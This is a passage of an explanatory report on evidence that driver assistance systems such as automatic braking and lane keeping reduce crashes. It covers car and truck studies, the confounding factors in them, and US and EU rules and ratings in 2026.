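Newer results from one carmaker are somewhat higher. CollisionWeek's *GM-UMTRI Study Finds Advanced Driver Assistance Features Cut Injury Crashes* (2026) reports reductions in injury crashes ranging from 14% for lane keeping assistance to 57% for automatic braking. The study, by General Motors and the University of Michigan, used more than 700,000 police-reported crashes involving model year 2020 to 2024 vehicles.

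The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and its partner, the Highway Loss Data Institute, use insurance claims as well as police reports. In their 2025 results, which the National Safety Council's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* summarises, all four groups of technology were associated with fewer crashes and claims. Earlier insurance research that PARTS cites found that some systems reduced claims for injuries to other people by up to 24%.

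Warnings look more effective in trucks. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Empirical Study Found Trucks with Lane Departure Warning Technology Had 21 Percent* (2024) summarises a study of 54,250 trucks in 117 fleets, which covered 5.72 billion miles over three years. Trucks with lane departure warning had a 21% lower crash rate than trucks without it. Compared with trucks that had no driver assistance, the rate was about 30% lower with forward collision warning and about 40% lower with both forward collision warning and automatic braking.

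The warning may not have caused all of these differences. The trucks dated from 2005 to 2021, and newer trucks are more likely to have both warnings and better brakes, tyres and lights. A fleet that pays for warnings may also train its drivers more carefully. If the 21% covers crashes of every kind, it is especially hard to attribute to a lane warning, which can prevent only crashes that begin with a truck leaving its lane.

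### Who has the equipment, and who uses it

Newer cars tend to crash less for other reasons too. PARTS corrects for this by measuring how crash rates changed with model year among cars without the equipment, then subtracting that trend from the results for cars built from 2020 onwards. It cannot correct for driving style, so if careful drivers are more likely to buy a car with automatic braking, some of the apparent benefit comes from their driving.

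Drivers who switch systems off, by contrast, lower the estimated benefit. PARTS knows which systems each car was built with, but not whether they were on at the time of a crash. It cites Insurance Institute for Highway Safety research showing that drivers use lane keeping systems less than other kinds of assistance. In the survey that Dahl cites, 35% of drivers did not use lane keeping assistance. If the same share of the drivers PARTS studied did not use it, and those drivers were otherwise like the rest, a 5.3% reduction across all cars would mean about 8% for those with the system on (5.3 ÷ 0.65).

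Drivers switching off lane departure warnings may also help explain why the warnings improved lane keeping in the field tests but have had no clear effect on crashes. Drivers in the road-departure test could not turn the warnings off, and those in the later car test could mute them for only two minutes at a time, but owners of ordinary cars are often freer to turn them off. Another possible reason is that drivers who are asleep or drunk may not respond to a warning, even if warnings improve everyone else's habits.

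PARTS's newest study, *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), examined conditions in which the equipment may work less well. It found that cars with automatic braking made up a larger share than expected of front-to-rear crashes involving older drivers, curves or wintry roads. Cars with lane assistance were overrepresented when drivers aged 65 or older ran off the road. These comparisons do not measure how effective the equipment is. Older people might be more likely to own cars with it, although PARTS used control crashes to check for such differences.

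### Rules and ratings in late 2026

US law does not yet require automatic braking on new cars, but the safety standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 gave carmakers until September 2029 to fit it to nearly all new cars and light trucks. Many carmakers already fit it voluntarily, and PARTS found too few recent cars without it to compare cars with and without it in the usual way.

The European Union's General Safety Regulation requires automatic braking, emergency lane keeping and a system that warns drivers who look away from the road for too long. This distraction warning became compulsory for newly approved models in July 2024 and for all new cars in July 2026. The gaze tracking the system needs could also help predict lane changes, but the regulation requires it only for detecting distraction.

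In the consumer ratings described in the first section, NHTSA rewards blind spot warnings, and Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol rewards cars that respond to distraction. None of these rules or ratings requires or rewards predicting the driver's next manoeuvre.
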